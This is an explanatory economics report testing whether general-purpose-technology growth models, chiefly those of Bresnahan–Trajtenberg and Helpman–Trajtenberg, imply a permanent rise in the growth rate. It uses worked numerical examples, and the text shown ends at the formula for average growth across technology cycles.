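# Whether general-purpose technology growth models permit a permanent rise in the growth rate

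## What counts as a permanent rise, and how to test a growth model for one

A general-purpose technology (GPT) is a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving for decades, and that makes its users' own innovation more productive. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. In this report, GPT does not refer to language models. The term goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), who asked in *General Purpose Technologies* why a handful of inventions seem to dominate whole eras of growth. Much of their answer concerns application sectors, the industries that buy the GPT as an input and do their own research to make use of it. A better GPT raises the payoff to that research, and better uses raise the payoff to improving the GPT. Economists call this two-way link innovational complementarity.

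Electric motors illustrate this. They supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Cheaper power accounts for only part of the resulting gain in productivity. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so factory owners had to group the machines close to the engine. Small electric motors let them put each machine wherever the work required it, and they reorganised their plants accordingly.

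All this makes an economy richer, but it doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate permanently. Growth models built around GPTs differ on whether it does, and classifying them requires more precise terms than "faster growth".

### Four outcomes

Suppose an economy's output per person grows by 2% a year, roughly the US rate over the past 150 years according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). With continuous compounding, output per person multiplies by 7.4 in a century. Now suppose a GPT arrives in year 0.

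Suppose a general-purpose technology raises output by 35% over what the economy would otherwise have produced, and the full gain takes thirty years to arrive. Growth runs at about 3% a year for those thirty years, then returns to its earlier 2%. After a century, output has multiplied by 10.0 instead of 7.4. The lasting 35% gain is a level effect, and the thirty years of faster growth are a temporary surge.

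A permanent rise in the growth rate looks the same at first, since growth again goes from 2% to 3%. But growth then stays at 3% without further shocks, and after a century output is 20.1 times its starting level. Under accelerating growth, the rate keeps rising. If it starts at 2% and gains 0.02 percentage points each year, it reaches 4% after a century.

| Path of output per person | Growth rate in year 100 | Multiple after 30 years | Multiple after 100 years | Multiple after 200 years |
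|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new GPT | 2% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Level effect, after a 30-year surge | 2% | 2.5 | 10.0 | 74 |
| Permanent rise in the growth rate | 3% | 2.5 | 20.1 | 403 |
| Accelerating growth | 4% | 2.0 | 20.1 | 2,981 |

The level effect and the permanent rise produce the same output path for thirty years. The permanent rise and the accelerating path meet in year 100 but are far apart a century later. Output figures from the early decades of a new technology are therefore not enough to determine which outcome is under way, so one has to examine the mechanism behind the growth.

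A growth effect changes the slope of the economy's long-run path, while a level effect moves the path up or down without changing its slope. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, credited this distinction to the simple neoclassical growth model.

In the extreme form of acceleration, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to output and again starts at 2%, output doubles after 25 years, when growth has reached 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25, and output becomes infinite in year 50. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type II" growth explosion, and reserve "Type I" for a growth rate that increases without bound but is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, adopt both labels and list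 a permanent increase in the growth rate separately, with the Industrial Revolution as their example, since it took global growth from near zero to more than 2% a year. They add that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth for ever. A rise in the growth rate is therefore permanent only in models that leave out limits such as land and energy. The real-world counterpart is an economy that follows such a path for a long time, until something runs short.

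### The light bulb and the dynamo

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to explain a level effect. After inventors found suitable filaments and cheap incandescent bulbs went on sale, workplaces gradually adopted them. Workers could see better and had fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster while adoption lasted. The gain was considerable because nearly all work needs light. Once the market was saturated, the bulb stopped adding to growth, but output per hour stayed higher than it would have been without it. The example is imperfect because, as Baily and colleagues concede, demand for electric light also led to central power stations, which had other effects.

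They argue that the electric dynamo, a GPT, affects growth for longer than the bulb does because it produces a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. The dynamo first replaces an older way of delivering power, then leads to a new factory layout and later to new products, and each of these spreads and saturates in turn.

A long-lasting rise in growth can still be temporary. Suppose a GPT prompts one follow-on invention per decade for a century, and each adds 3% to output. Growth runs about 0.3 percentage points faster for a hundred years and then returns to 2%, leaving output 34% higher, which is a level effect. Even an endless series of inventions isn't enough if the gains keep shrinking. If the first adds 15% and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 33%. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues,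 2026), the journal version of the argument, again credits GPTs with "longer-lasting growth effects", but nothing in it requires those effects to be permanent.

### The parts of a growth model

A growth model starts from a production function, an equation that gives the economy's output for any amounts of capital and labour. A common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and the like) and L is labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, historically about a third in developed countries. The two exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output, a property with the name of constant returns to scale. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, remarked that this amounts to assuming away any scarce resource, such as land, that nobody can increase. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity: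 output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. If A rises by 10%, the same workers with the same machines produce 10% more.

Piling up capital cannot keep output per person growing in this setting. Because α is less than one, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. If people invest a fixed share of output, capital in the long run grows exactly as fast as output does. That fact yields the growth rate. Output growth equals the growth of A, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1−α) times the growth of labour. Setting capital growth equal to output growth and rearranging gives

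growth of output per person = (growth of A) / (1 − α)

With α at one third, A has to grow by 1.33% a year for output per person to grow by 2%. The growth rate of A is divided by 1−α because better technology raises output, people invest part of the increase, and the new capital raises output again. For the same reason, a 22% rise in A raises output per person by 35% once capital has adjusted.

Jones defines a balanced growth path as a situation in which all variables grow at constant exponential rates. A higher saving rate raises the level of such a path, because the economy has more capital per unit of output, but it does not increase the path's growth rate.

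So far nothing explains why A grows. In research-based models the explanation is an equation for new ideas, which in a simple form reads

growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. θ is research productivity, or how much a given effort achieves at a given state of knowledge. β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that the same researchers can produce. If β is 0, the level of A doesn't affect that growth, and if β is negative, a higher A increases it. Jones also raises research effort to a power, to allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Setting that power to one keeps the formulas short.

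Let research effort grow at the rate n. The growth of A can be constant only if the increase in S exactly offsets the drag from A^(−β), which requires n to equal β times the growth rate of A. On the balanced growth path, then,

growth rate of A = n / β

growth of output per person = n / (β × (1 − α))

If research effort grows by 4% a year and β is 3, A grows by 1.33% a year and output per person by 2%, as in the table above.

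### A test in four steps

For example, suppose a GPT is also a method of invention, as the microscope was, and gives researchers a one-time, permanent 82% increase in productivity. In the equation, θ rises by 82%.

**Finding the long-run growth rate** means requiring every growth rate to be constant and solving, as above. Sometimes there is no solution. Trammell and Korinek show that with β below zero, even a constant number of researchers brings infinite output at a finite date, so the model belongs under accelerating growth. If a balanced growth path does exist, we must also check that the economy moves towards it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives conditions for this in a model with research and capital, and finds that the innovation process can itself generate instability. In the trial case the economy does move towards its path, because if A gets ahead, ideas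 become harder to find and growth slows until the path catches up.

**One test is whether any property of the GPT appears in the formula for long-run growth.** The long-run rate here is n / (β × (1−α)), which does not include θ, so growth returns to 2% however much better the researchers' tools have become. θ does raise the level of the growth path. On a balanced growth path A is proportional to θ^(1/β), and the cube root of 1.82 is 1.22, so total factor productivity ends up 22% higher and output per person 35% higher, the level effect from the table. The growth of A jumps from 1.33% to 2.43% a year when the GPT arrives, and half of the excess is gone after about eleven years. After thirty years A is 16% above its old path, with the rest of the 22% still to come.

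The saving rate and the share of people doing research are also missing from the formula, and *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* likewise finds that they mainly set long-run levels. But capital's share, α, is in the formula, and a GPT that raised it from a third to a half would raise growth from 2% to 2.67%. Aghion and colleagues obtain this kind of effect from Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, but object that automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and capital shares were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. A change in a property that appears in the formula could therefore raise growth permanently, but the predicted effect also has to be consistent with the historical record.

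**The next test is whether one technology is enough or the result needs an endless supply.** An economy that receives a new GPT every thirty years, each raising output by 35%, grows one percentage point faster than it would without them for as long as they keep arriving. The size of a GPT and the interval between arrivals both appear in the formula for long-run growth, so a model of this economy passes the previous step. But each GPT has only a level effect, and if the arrivals stop, growth returns to its old rate within thirty years. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected every dominant GPT to meet steep diminishing returns eventually and be replaced by a successor, so dependence on a supply of successors is the normal case. In a model with that dependence, the lasting growth comes from whatever produces the successors, and the modeller should explain what that is.

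**Does the result survive small changes in the assumptions?** If β in the trial case is exactly zero and research effort is constant, the growth rate of A is θ × S, so raising θ by 82% raises that growth rate by 82% permanently. Growth in output per person rises from 2% to 3.6% a year. This rise is permanent but fragile. If β is slightly above zero, the same improvement in research has only a level effect, and if β is slightly below zero, output explodes. Even when β is exactly zero, any steady growth in the number of researchers makes the growth rate climb without end. Trammell and Korinek call this a knife-edge case. Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous, and those in which a lasting change in research raises growth permanently are called fully endogenous.

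Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, similarly complained that the growth theory of his day had begun by finding special ways to assume constant returns to capital, which he called "a very nonrobust assumption".

A model should not be rejected just for containing an exact proportionality, though, because growth at a constant rate needs one somewhere. Jones admits that his own model assumes population grows in proportion to its size, and he defends this on the grounds that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. He finds no comparable reason to accept the assumption by which Lucas made human capital (people's accumulated skill) a source of endless growth. Lucas's assumption requires a child whose parents have twice the human capital to learn twice as much per hour of study. For this part of the test, the comparison suggests allowing a knife-edge assumption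 if there is some independent reason to think it true. Jones's defence supports the form of the population equation but leaves open whether population will keep growing, and he lists slowing or negative population growth among the reasons why growth could fall.

Fragility in this sense also matters mainly in the very long run. Jones calculates that growth in A takes 14 years to move halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% when β is 3, and 203 years when β is 0.2. Over the next few decades, a small positive β therefore gives nearly the same growth as a β of zero, even though the small positive β produces a level effect and the β of zero a permanent rise.

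### Common mistakes

Because these adjustments are slow, the most common mistake is to treat a transition as the long run. American growth since 1950 is an example. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in GDP per person, Jones attributes about 0.5 to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of workers and resources, and 0.7 to a rising share of people in research. Each of these has a limit. Years of schooling are limited by lifespan, for example, and the share of people in research can't exceed 100%. In his framework they are all level effects, and only the remaining 0.3 points, from population growth, can continue indefinitely. Jones says the split is rough, and the figure for allocation is little better than a guess. But if the split is roughly right, seventy years of steady growth came mostly from overlapping temporary increases, and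 taking 2% as the long-run rate would overstate it about sixfold.

Another mistake is to confuse a rise caused by one technology with growth sustained by many. In the economy that gets a 35% GPT every thirty years, the next arrival only keeps the growth rate where it was. To raise the rate, GPTs would have to become larger or more frequent. One every fifteen years, for example, would add two percentage points to growth instead of one. So a long history of GPTs alongside steady growth is not evidence that any of them raised the growth rate, though growth might well have been lower without them.

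Lastly, a modeller can assume a permanent rise through the choice of a parameter. Suppose computing makes up a tenth of the economy's costs, and the model has it improve by 5% a year for ever. Computing then permanently adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, but only because the 5% rate was assumed to be permanent. Anyone who expects that rate to decline will get a level effect from the same equations. Setting β to zero also builds in a permanent rise, but this is harder to notice because it looks like a simplification. A modeller can test for either assumption by letting the rate of improvement slowly fall, or raising β slightly above zero, and recalculating the long-run growth rate.

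## Testing the Bresnahan–Trajtenberg model of one technology and its users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg circulated their model in 1992 and published it in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. It covers a single GPT and the industries that buy it, and has no labour force, no saving and no production function for the whole economy. The paper addresses growth only near the end, through an estimate of the extra income that invention creates. The model does determine how good the technology and its uses become, so before applying the four-step test we have to work out whether anything in it keeps them improving.

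### Quality, technology and the two reaction functions

The producer of the GPT chooses its quality, z, and each application sector chooses the level of its own technology, T. If the GPT is the microprocessor and the application sector makes personal computers, z covers properties such as the number of transistors and the clock speed, and T is the effective speed of the finished machine. In reality, each would be a long list of properties, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat each as a single number.

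An application sector picks T to maximise

π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where w is the price of the GPT, π is the sector's payoff before research costs, and C is the research cost of reaching T. A better GPT raises π and a dearer one lowers it. Research costs rise more and more steeply as T goes up. Innovational complementarity now has an exact form:

∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

The left-hand side measures how much one more unit of z adds to the payoff from one more unit of T. When it is positive, a computer maker gains more from improving its own design if the processor is better. The order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so the same condition means a better processor is worth more to a firm with a better design.

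The sector raises T until the last unit brings in only what it costs. A higher z increases what that unit brings in, so the best T rises with z. Economists call this relationship a reaction function. Its slope equals the complementarity term above divided by the rate at which the net return to further research falls. The function is therefore steeper when complementarity is stronger or when returns to research diminish more slowly.

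The GPT producer earns a margin of w minus the unit cost c on every unit it sells, and pays for the research behind z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that better technology in the application sectors raises their demand for the GPT, and raises it more when the GPT is better. The producer's best z therefore rises with T, so its reaction function also slopes upward. Where the two reaction functions cross, neither the producer nor the application sectors want to change their choices.

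The number of users also adjusts, because higher quality or a lower price makes the GPT worth buying in more sectors. The transistor went into hearing aids, then radios, then televisions and computers. It eventually replaced the gears in clocks because mass production had made standard circuits so cheap, even though digital circuits need many more steps to do the same job. There can also be more than one crossing point, typically one with low quality and one with high. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg study the best one, so the shortfall they find does not come from the economy settling at a worse one.

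### Too little invention

A small example of my own, not from the paper, shows where the shortfall comes from. A GPT and one application sector together produce a gain of 2z + 2T + zT, and research costs the producer z² and the sector T². The two sides split the gain equally, which is a rough stand-in for the price of the GPT. Each side maximises half the gain minus its own research cost, so the producer chooses z = 0.5 + 0.25T and the sector chooses T = 0.5 + 0.25z, which gives z = T = 0.67. A planner who counted the whole gain and both costs would set z and T at 2, raising the gain net of research costs from 2.2 to 4.

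Changing the split doesn't get them there. If the producer takes everything, the application sector stops doing research, z rises only to 1, and the net gain falls to 1. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg make the same argument about prices. Selling the GPT at cost gives its users the right incentive to innovate, but leaves the producer with nothing to pay for research. If the producer could charge each user the full value of the GPT, it would have the right incentive, but its users would have none. At any price in between, both sides do too little research. This is the vertical externality, in which each side's research benefits the other but neither can collect the full value of what it provides.

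The horizontal externality runs between the users. If a second, identical application sector joins the example, the producer serves two customers and raises z from 0.67 to 1.43. The original sector responds by raising its own T from 0.67 to 0.86, and its net payoff rises from 1.11 to 2.16. It pays the newcomer nothing for this benefit, so sectors join too rarely and innovate too little when they do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that large, demanding customers can partly make up for this shortfall. The US Defense Department, IBM and the Bell telephone system did so for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, as the railways did for steel in the nineteenth century.

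Binding contracts are another possible remedy. If the producer and one sector agree to choose z and T jointly, they choose higher levels of both, and every other sector gains too. But each sector would rather leave the contracting to another sector, so the original problem recurs at the contracting stage.

In general, the social optimum has a better GPT, better technology in every application sector and at least as many sectors using the GPT. The proof assumes that the producer's share of the total benefit doesn't grow as quality improves, which may not hold. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find this assumption more plausible than the opposite but do not derive it. Either way, the result concerns the level of technology. A subsidy that moved the example from 0.67 to 2 would triple the quality of the technology once, with no further improvement.

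### Alternating moves and foresight

In the version described so far, everyone chooses once. To follow the process over time, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg borrowed a game from Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987), which designed it for two rival firms choosing how much to produce. One firm chooses in odd periods and the other in even ones, and each choice lasts two periods. A firm's strategy depends only on its rival's current output. A pair of strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm would ever gain by departing from its own. For quadratic profit functions, Maskin and Tirole found exactly one such equilibrium in which each firm's output is a linear function of its rival's. In that equilibrium, output converges to a steady state from any starting point.

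Alternating moves are a rather arbitrary assumption for rival producers, as Maskin and Tirole admit, but they suit a general-purpose technology and its users better. A period becomes the time one side needs to develop its next generation once it has the other side's latest one. For example, a computer maker can't finish a machine before the processor exists.

Each player weights payoffs one period ahead by a discount factor

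δ = exp(−r × τ)

where r is the interest rate and τ is the length of a period. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also read δ as a measure of technological foresight. A player who has no idea what the other side will develop next can only act as if nothing will change, which is what a player with δ at zero does. They connect δ to the way an industry is organised by supposing that firms can do part of their development in advance. Computer makers in 1991 knew that Intel's next processor, the 586, was due in late 1992 with about 2 million transistors and at least twice the performance of its predecessor. They could start designing for it, though they needed the chip in hand to finish. Information also went the other way: Intel made other computer parts at no profit, partly to learn what its future processors ought to include. If r is 10% a year and a generation takes two years, δ is 0.82. If firms can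 do half the work beforehand, the effective wait is one year and δ rises to 0.90.

More foresight raises z and T both in the long run and at each step on the way there, so the approach is faster. This is because a player who looks ahead expects the other to respond. For example, a better processor now will lead to better computers later, which will increase demand for processors.

We can measure the effect of foresight by playing the earlier example as an alternating game. Without foresight (δ = 0), z and T converge to 0.67, as before. They converge to 0.75 when δ is 0.5, and to nearly 0.79 when δ is close to 1. The first reply to a GPT of zero quality also rises, from 0.50 to 0.69. Foresight therefore speeds up the start and raises the long-run level, but that level remains far below the planner's 2 because foresight doesn't let anyone capture the benefits they give to others. Bresnahan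 and Trajtenberg describe invention in this model as "too little, too late", and better forecasting mostly reduces the delay.

The verdict on long-run growth depends on this convergence. In Maskin and Tirole's game the reaction functions slope down: when one firm expands, its rival cuts back. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg need them to slope up, and call the difference "just a technicality". That is true of the example above, where the complementarity is mild. But suppose it were strong enough to give both reaction functions a slope of 0.8 when nobody looks ahead.

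Under Maskin and Tirole's conditions with the sign reversed, no equilibrium with linear reactions exists once δ exceeds about 0.26. Above that value, each side's extra investment prompts such a strong response from the other that investing still more is always profitable. When δ is close to 1, the limit on the slopes is about 0.65.

The result is also less certain when payoffs aren't quadratic. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg credit R. A. Dana and L. Montrucchio with extending it to all concave payoff functions. In Maskin and Tirole's narrower summary of that work, equilibria exist and approach the one-shot outcome as δ goes to zero, but any pair of smooth reaction functions can be an equilibrium of some game if δ is small enough, including pairs under which play never converges. Convergence is therefore safest to assume when payoffs are close to quadratic and complementarity is moderate.

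Poor foresight can also prevent a GPT from appearing. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, analyses a GPT with two possible applications, where inventors may not know what people in other industries could invent. Suppose the GPT costs 10 to develop, is worth 6 to its inventor on its own, and would earn the inventor another 5 from each application. An inventor who is certain that both applications will follow expects a profit of 6. One who gives each a 30% chance expects a loss of 1 and doesn't start. The break-even probability is 40%. Stronger patents do little to help, and they do nothing if the inventor can't foresee the applications at all, because a larger share of income the inventor doesn't expect provides no incentive. Sometimes the applications come first, and inventors develop the general technology after seeing what the applications have in common. In all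 these cases, foresight affects whether and when the gains arrive.

### From rents to a growth equation

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe their analysis as partial equilibrium: it covers some markets and takes the rest of the economy as given. To relate it to aggregate growth, they add up the rents (income above what the inputs would earn elsewhere) that invention creates on the way to the long-run equilibrium. If the general-purpose technology eventually spreads to a large part of the economy, those rents should show up in total productivity.

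Suppose an outside event makes the GPT cheaper to improve. Its producer raises z, and the application sectors respond by raising T. Each improvement yields a return to the side that makes it and a spillover to the other side. Together they also yield a gain that neither would have produced alone, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call super-additivity. In the example, where the total gain is 2z + 2T + zT and both variables start at 1, raising either one to 2 adds 3. Raising both to 2 adds 7, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains.

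They put these pieces into a formula by the economist Zvi Griliches that relates productivity growth to research spending. With slightly simplified notation, the result is

productivity growth = λ + b_g × C_g + b_A × C_A + b_gA × C_g × C_A + error

C_g is research spending by the producer of the general-purpose technology, and C_A is total research spending by the application sectors. λ is the growth that would occur without this spending. The coefficients b_g and b_A capture own returns and spillovers, and b_gA measures the strength of innovational complementarity.

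Suppose λ is 1% a year, C_g is 1% of output, C_A is 3%, b_g is 0.2, and the other two coefficients are each 0.1. Productivity then grows by 1.8% a year. Doubling both kinds of research raises growth to 3.2%, so the part due to research more than doubles, from 0.8 points to 2.2. Moving one percentage point of spending from the application sectors to the GPT raises growth from 1.8% to 2.0% with no increase in total research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected b_g to be much larger than b_A, since every user benefits from a better GPT. They did not estimate the equation, and they expected that it would be difficult to identify all the application sectors and find data on their research.

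In this model, growth stays above λ only until z and T reach their long-run levels. If spending and the coefficients stayed constant, the equation would give productivity growth of 1.8% for ever. But spending here means spending that moves z and T to new levels, and a footnote to the derivation sets it at zero in equilibrium, so all three research terms vanish and growth returns to λ. The coefficient b_gA also falls before then. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect it to be high early in a GPT's era and lower later, and they regard its decline as the sign that the technology's time as an engine of growth is ending.

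The equation could also produce accelerating growth only because of the choice of units. If C_g and C_A were amounts of money instead of shares of output, both would increase as the economy grew, and with fixed coefficients the growth rate would rise too.

### How far the feedback can go

Whether two technologies can keep improving each other forever depends on the slopes of the reaction functions. The following calculation uses the model but is not a result from the paper, and it assumes that neither side looks ahead.

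Let both reaction functions be straight lines with a slope of 0.8. A lasting fall in the cost of improving the GPT leads its producer to raise z by 1. The application sectors reply by raising T by 0.8, and the producer answers with a further 0.64. Each round's gain in z is 0.64 times the one before:

1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.78

Feedback nearly triples the initial improvement and then adds nothing more. If each side needs two years per generation, a round takes four years and about 89% of the gain arrives within twenty. A lasting fall in cost therefore raises the level permanently but the growth rate only temporarily. A one-off jump in z that left the reaction functions unchanged would fade away completely.

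The outcome depends on the product of the two slopes and, when that product is 1 or greater, also on how one measures quality.

| Product of slopes | Gain in z after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Final gain | If z and T are ordinary quantities | If z and T are logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2.75 | 2.78 | 2.78 | Level effect | Level effect |
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 | Level effect | Level effect |
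| 1.00 | 10 | 20 | No limit | Growth rate falls towards zero | Permanent rise in the growth rate |
| 1.21 | 27 | 211 | No limit | Growth settles at 21% a round | Accelerating growth |

When the product is exactly 1, the two lines are parallel after the shock and never meet, and quality rises by the same amount every round. If quality is measured in ordinary units, the percentage increase shrinks, since going from 100 to 101 is a rise of 1% and going from 200 to 201 is a rise of only 0.5%. In logarithms, equal steps are equal percentages, so if the initial improvement is 10%, quality then improves by 10% every round forever. With a product of 0.64, the same initial improvement leads to a final gain of 30%.

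When the product is above 1, the steps keep growing. If quality is measured in ordinary units, its growth rate is constant in the long run. With quality in logarithms, the growth rate rises by 21% each round without limit, although quality stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of growth a Type I explosion.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg don't specify a unit for z. Logarithms fit their own figures better, at least for chips, because the number of components on a chip had doubled roughly every year for over 25 years. But this doesn't show that the product of the slopes was 1. They attribute much of the progress to independent scientific advances and to learning in production, and steady outside improvements can produce steady growth even when the feedback is weak. Steady growth in z also doesn't establish steady growth in output, since the model has no equation connecting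 the two.

Real reaction functions are also unlikely to be straight. If they flatten out as technology improves, the product of their slopes can start above 1 and later fall below it. Suppose it is 1.2 for the first five rounds and 0.64 afterwards. The steps grow from 1 to about 2.5, which looks like accelerating growth, but they then shrink toward zero, and the total gain is about 14. An economy moving from the low crossing point to the high one would follow a similar path.

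### Applying the test

In the long run z and T are constant and productivity grows at λ, which the model takes as given. λ does not depend on any property of the GPT. Complementarity, the price of the GPT, the number of users and the quality of foresight affect the long-run levels or the speed of convergence to them. So within the model one GPT produces a level effect, possibly a very large one.

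Small changes in the slopes don't change this result. Raising both from 0.8 to 0.85 increases the total gain from 2.78 to 3.60, but improvement still stops. Permanent improvement at a constant rate requires the product of the slopes, measured in logarithms, to be exactly 1, and the paper gives no independent reason to expect that. A more serious challenge is that the convergence result can fail when strong complementarity is combined with good foresight. That would remove the proof that improvement stops, but it would not show that improvement continues. Lasting growth would require research costs and payoffs that sustain the feedback at every level of technology, despite the diminishing returns that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect.

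### The "engines of growth" objection

The phrase "engines of growth" arguably overstates the result, since the technology in the model raises growth only until it reaches a resting point. The paper's title ends in a question mark, but later readers have often dropped it. The US National Science Board (2018), in *Science & Engineering Indicators*, wrote that the complementarities between a GPT and its applications "can lead to sustained economic growth". The model supports this claim if "sustained" means lasting for decades, but not if it means growth without end from a single technology.

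Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected each GPT to have a successor, so their account of growth was not meant to rely on a single technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, point out that the 1995 article has "a handful" of GPTs in every period. On this reading, growth comes from the whole succession of GPTs, each renewing it when it would otherwise decline.

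Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe how a renewal of this kind can happen. IBM's mainframe computers first brought large gains to big organisations. Progress then slowed because IBM's dominance kept rivals out of that market. Minicomputers and workstations developed by serving customers the mainframe didn't suit. Growth picked up again once they were good enough to compete for IBM's original customers. In this account the slowdown came from market structure, so a shrinking b_gA need not mean that the technical possibilities have run out.

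The reply is a fair reading of what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind, but their equations contain only one GPT. Its successor comes from scientific breakthroughs outside the model, and so does any growth that lasts beyond the first technology's era. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, builds the succession of GPTs into a growth model.

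## Testing the Helpman–Trajtenberg model of successive technologies

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg circulated *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* in 1994, and it appeared in 1998 in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, which Helpman edited. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had modelled a single GPT, but this paper models a sequence of them. New GPTs arrive at regular intervals, and each is more productive than the last by a fixed factor. People in the model can't affect when GPTs arrive or how much better each one is. They decide how much labour to put into preparing the latest GPT for use, and when to switch to it.

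### Components before use

A new GPT isn't profitable to use until somebody has invented its components, the complementary inputs it needs. For electric power, these would include motors, switches and wiring. Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, summarises the model and notes that components for one GPT don't suit the next. Each new GPT therefore starts with no components, while its predecessor already has a full set.

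Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, their 1996 sequel, describe the first paper as adding GPTs to a growth model by Gene Grossman and Helpman. In models of that family, inventing a component takes a fixed amount of labour, and the inventor then has a monopoly on selling it. A simple production function in the same style is

output = q^i × N^ε × X

where i is the GPT's place in the sequence and q is the step size. If q is 1.5, each GPT yields 50% more output than the last from the same number of components and workers. N is the number of different components available for the GPT, and X is the number of workers who make them. The exponent ε measures how much variety helps. When ε is 1, doubling the number of components doubles what the same workers produce, because more specialised parts do each job better.

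Producers use whichever GPT gives them more output per worker. They switch to the new one when

q × (new components)^ε = (old components)^ε

With q at 1.5 and ε at 1, the new GPT catches up once it has two-thirds as many components as the old one. If ε is 0.5, it needs only 44% as many, because variety matters less. A larger step also makes the switch happen earlier. With q at 2 and ε at 1, the new GPT needs only half as many components as the old one.

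### One cycle in numbers

Suppose a new GPT arrives every thirty years, q is 1.5, ε is 1, and the old GPT has 120 components. When the new GPT arrives, a tenth of the workforce moves from production to research and develops five components a year. After 24 years the new GPT has 120 components, and the researchers return to production. The example fixes the number of researchers to keep the arithmetic simple, but in the full model expected profits determine it.

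| Years since arrival | Components for the new GPT | Share of workers in research | GPT in use | Output of goods | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0 | 0% | Old | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 10% | Old | 90 | 100 |
| 16 | 80 | 10% | Switch to new | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 10% | New | 112.5 | 125 |
| 25 to 30 | 120 | 0% | New | 150 | 150 |

For sixteen years output is 10% lower than before, because a tenth of the workers are developing components that nobody can use yet. The two technologies are equally productive at the switch, so output doesn't jump. Between years 16 and 24 it rises from 90 to 150, an average of 6.4% a year, as researchers add more components and, at the end, return to production. Output then stays at 150 until the next GPT arrives and another tenth of the workforce leaves production.

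The title *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* refers to these two phases. Helpman and Trajtenberg find that in the first phase output and productivity "grow slowly or even decline", so they may fall but do not have to.

Investors have to pay the researchers during the first phase, when their components earn nothing. A component finished in year 1 is first sold fifteen years later. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar of profit fifteen years away is worth 47 cents today, so investors will fund early research only if they expect large profits after the switch. After the switch, a new component can be sold immediately, but each addition lowers the profit per component until further research is no longer profitable. The example assumes this happens in year 24.

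### Wages, profits and share prices

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, real wages stagnate and the share of profits in GDP falls during the first phase. Output, wages and profits rise in the second phase. Wages stall at first because they depend on how much a production worker can make, which doesn't change while producers use the old GPT with the same 120 components. After the switch, every additional component makes production workers more productive, and the real wage in the example reaches 150 by year 24.

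Profits fall because they come from selling components, and fewer people now make them. With ε at 1, a component's inventor charges twice the labour cost, so half of the economy's income is profit when everyone works in production. Moving a tenth of the workers into research lowers that share to 47%. The initial share is unrealistically high; with ε at 0.5 it would be a third.

How far GDP falls when the new GPT arrives depends on the same markup and on how statisticians treat research. If they count research as investment and value it at cost, a worker who moves from production to research adds half as much to GDP as before. GDP then drops by 5%, although the output of goods drops by 10%. Without the markup, this measure of GDP wouldn't fall at all. If statisticians leave research out, GDP falls by the full 10%.

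Helpman and Trajtenberg also extend the model to include skilled and unskilled workers. Skilled workers gain when the new GPT arrives, as one would expect if research mostly employs them, while unskilled workers' wages stagnate until the second phase.

Share prices fall sharply for much of the first phase, recover towards its end and rise in the second. Petsas traces this to the value of the components. During the first phase, investors value components for both GPTs, but the old ones will earn profits for only a limited time. At 5% interest, the right to sixteen more years of profit is worth about 11 times the annual profit, and the right to four more years only 3.6 times. The new GPT starts with no components, so for some years it adds little value to offset the old firms' losses. After the switch, only the new components are worth anything, because everyone knows producers will never go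 back to the old ones.

### Average growth over many cycles

The economy in the example has no balanced growth path, because growth is negative at the start of each cycle, fast in the second phase and zero at the end. A growth rate measured over part of a cycle is therefore a poor guide to long-run growth, which has to be measured from one point in a cycle to the same point in the next.

Suppose the cycle has settled down, so that each GPT ends up with the same number of components and the division of labour follows the same timetable every time. Between year 20 of one cycle and year 20 of the next, N and X are then unchanged. Only i has gone up, by one, so output has been multiplied by q. With D years between arrivals,

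average growth rate = ln(q) / D

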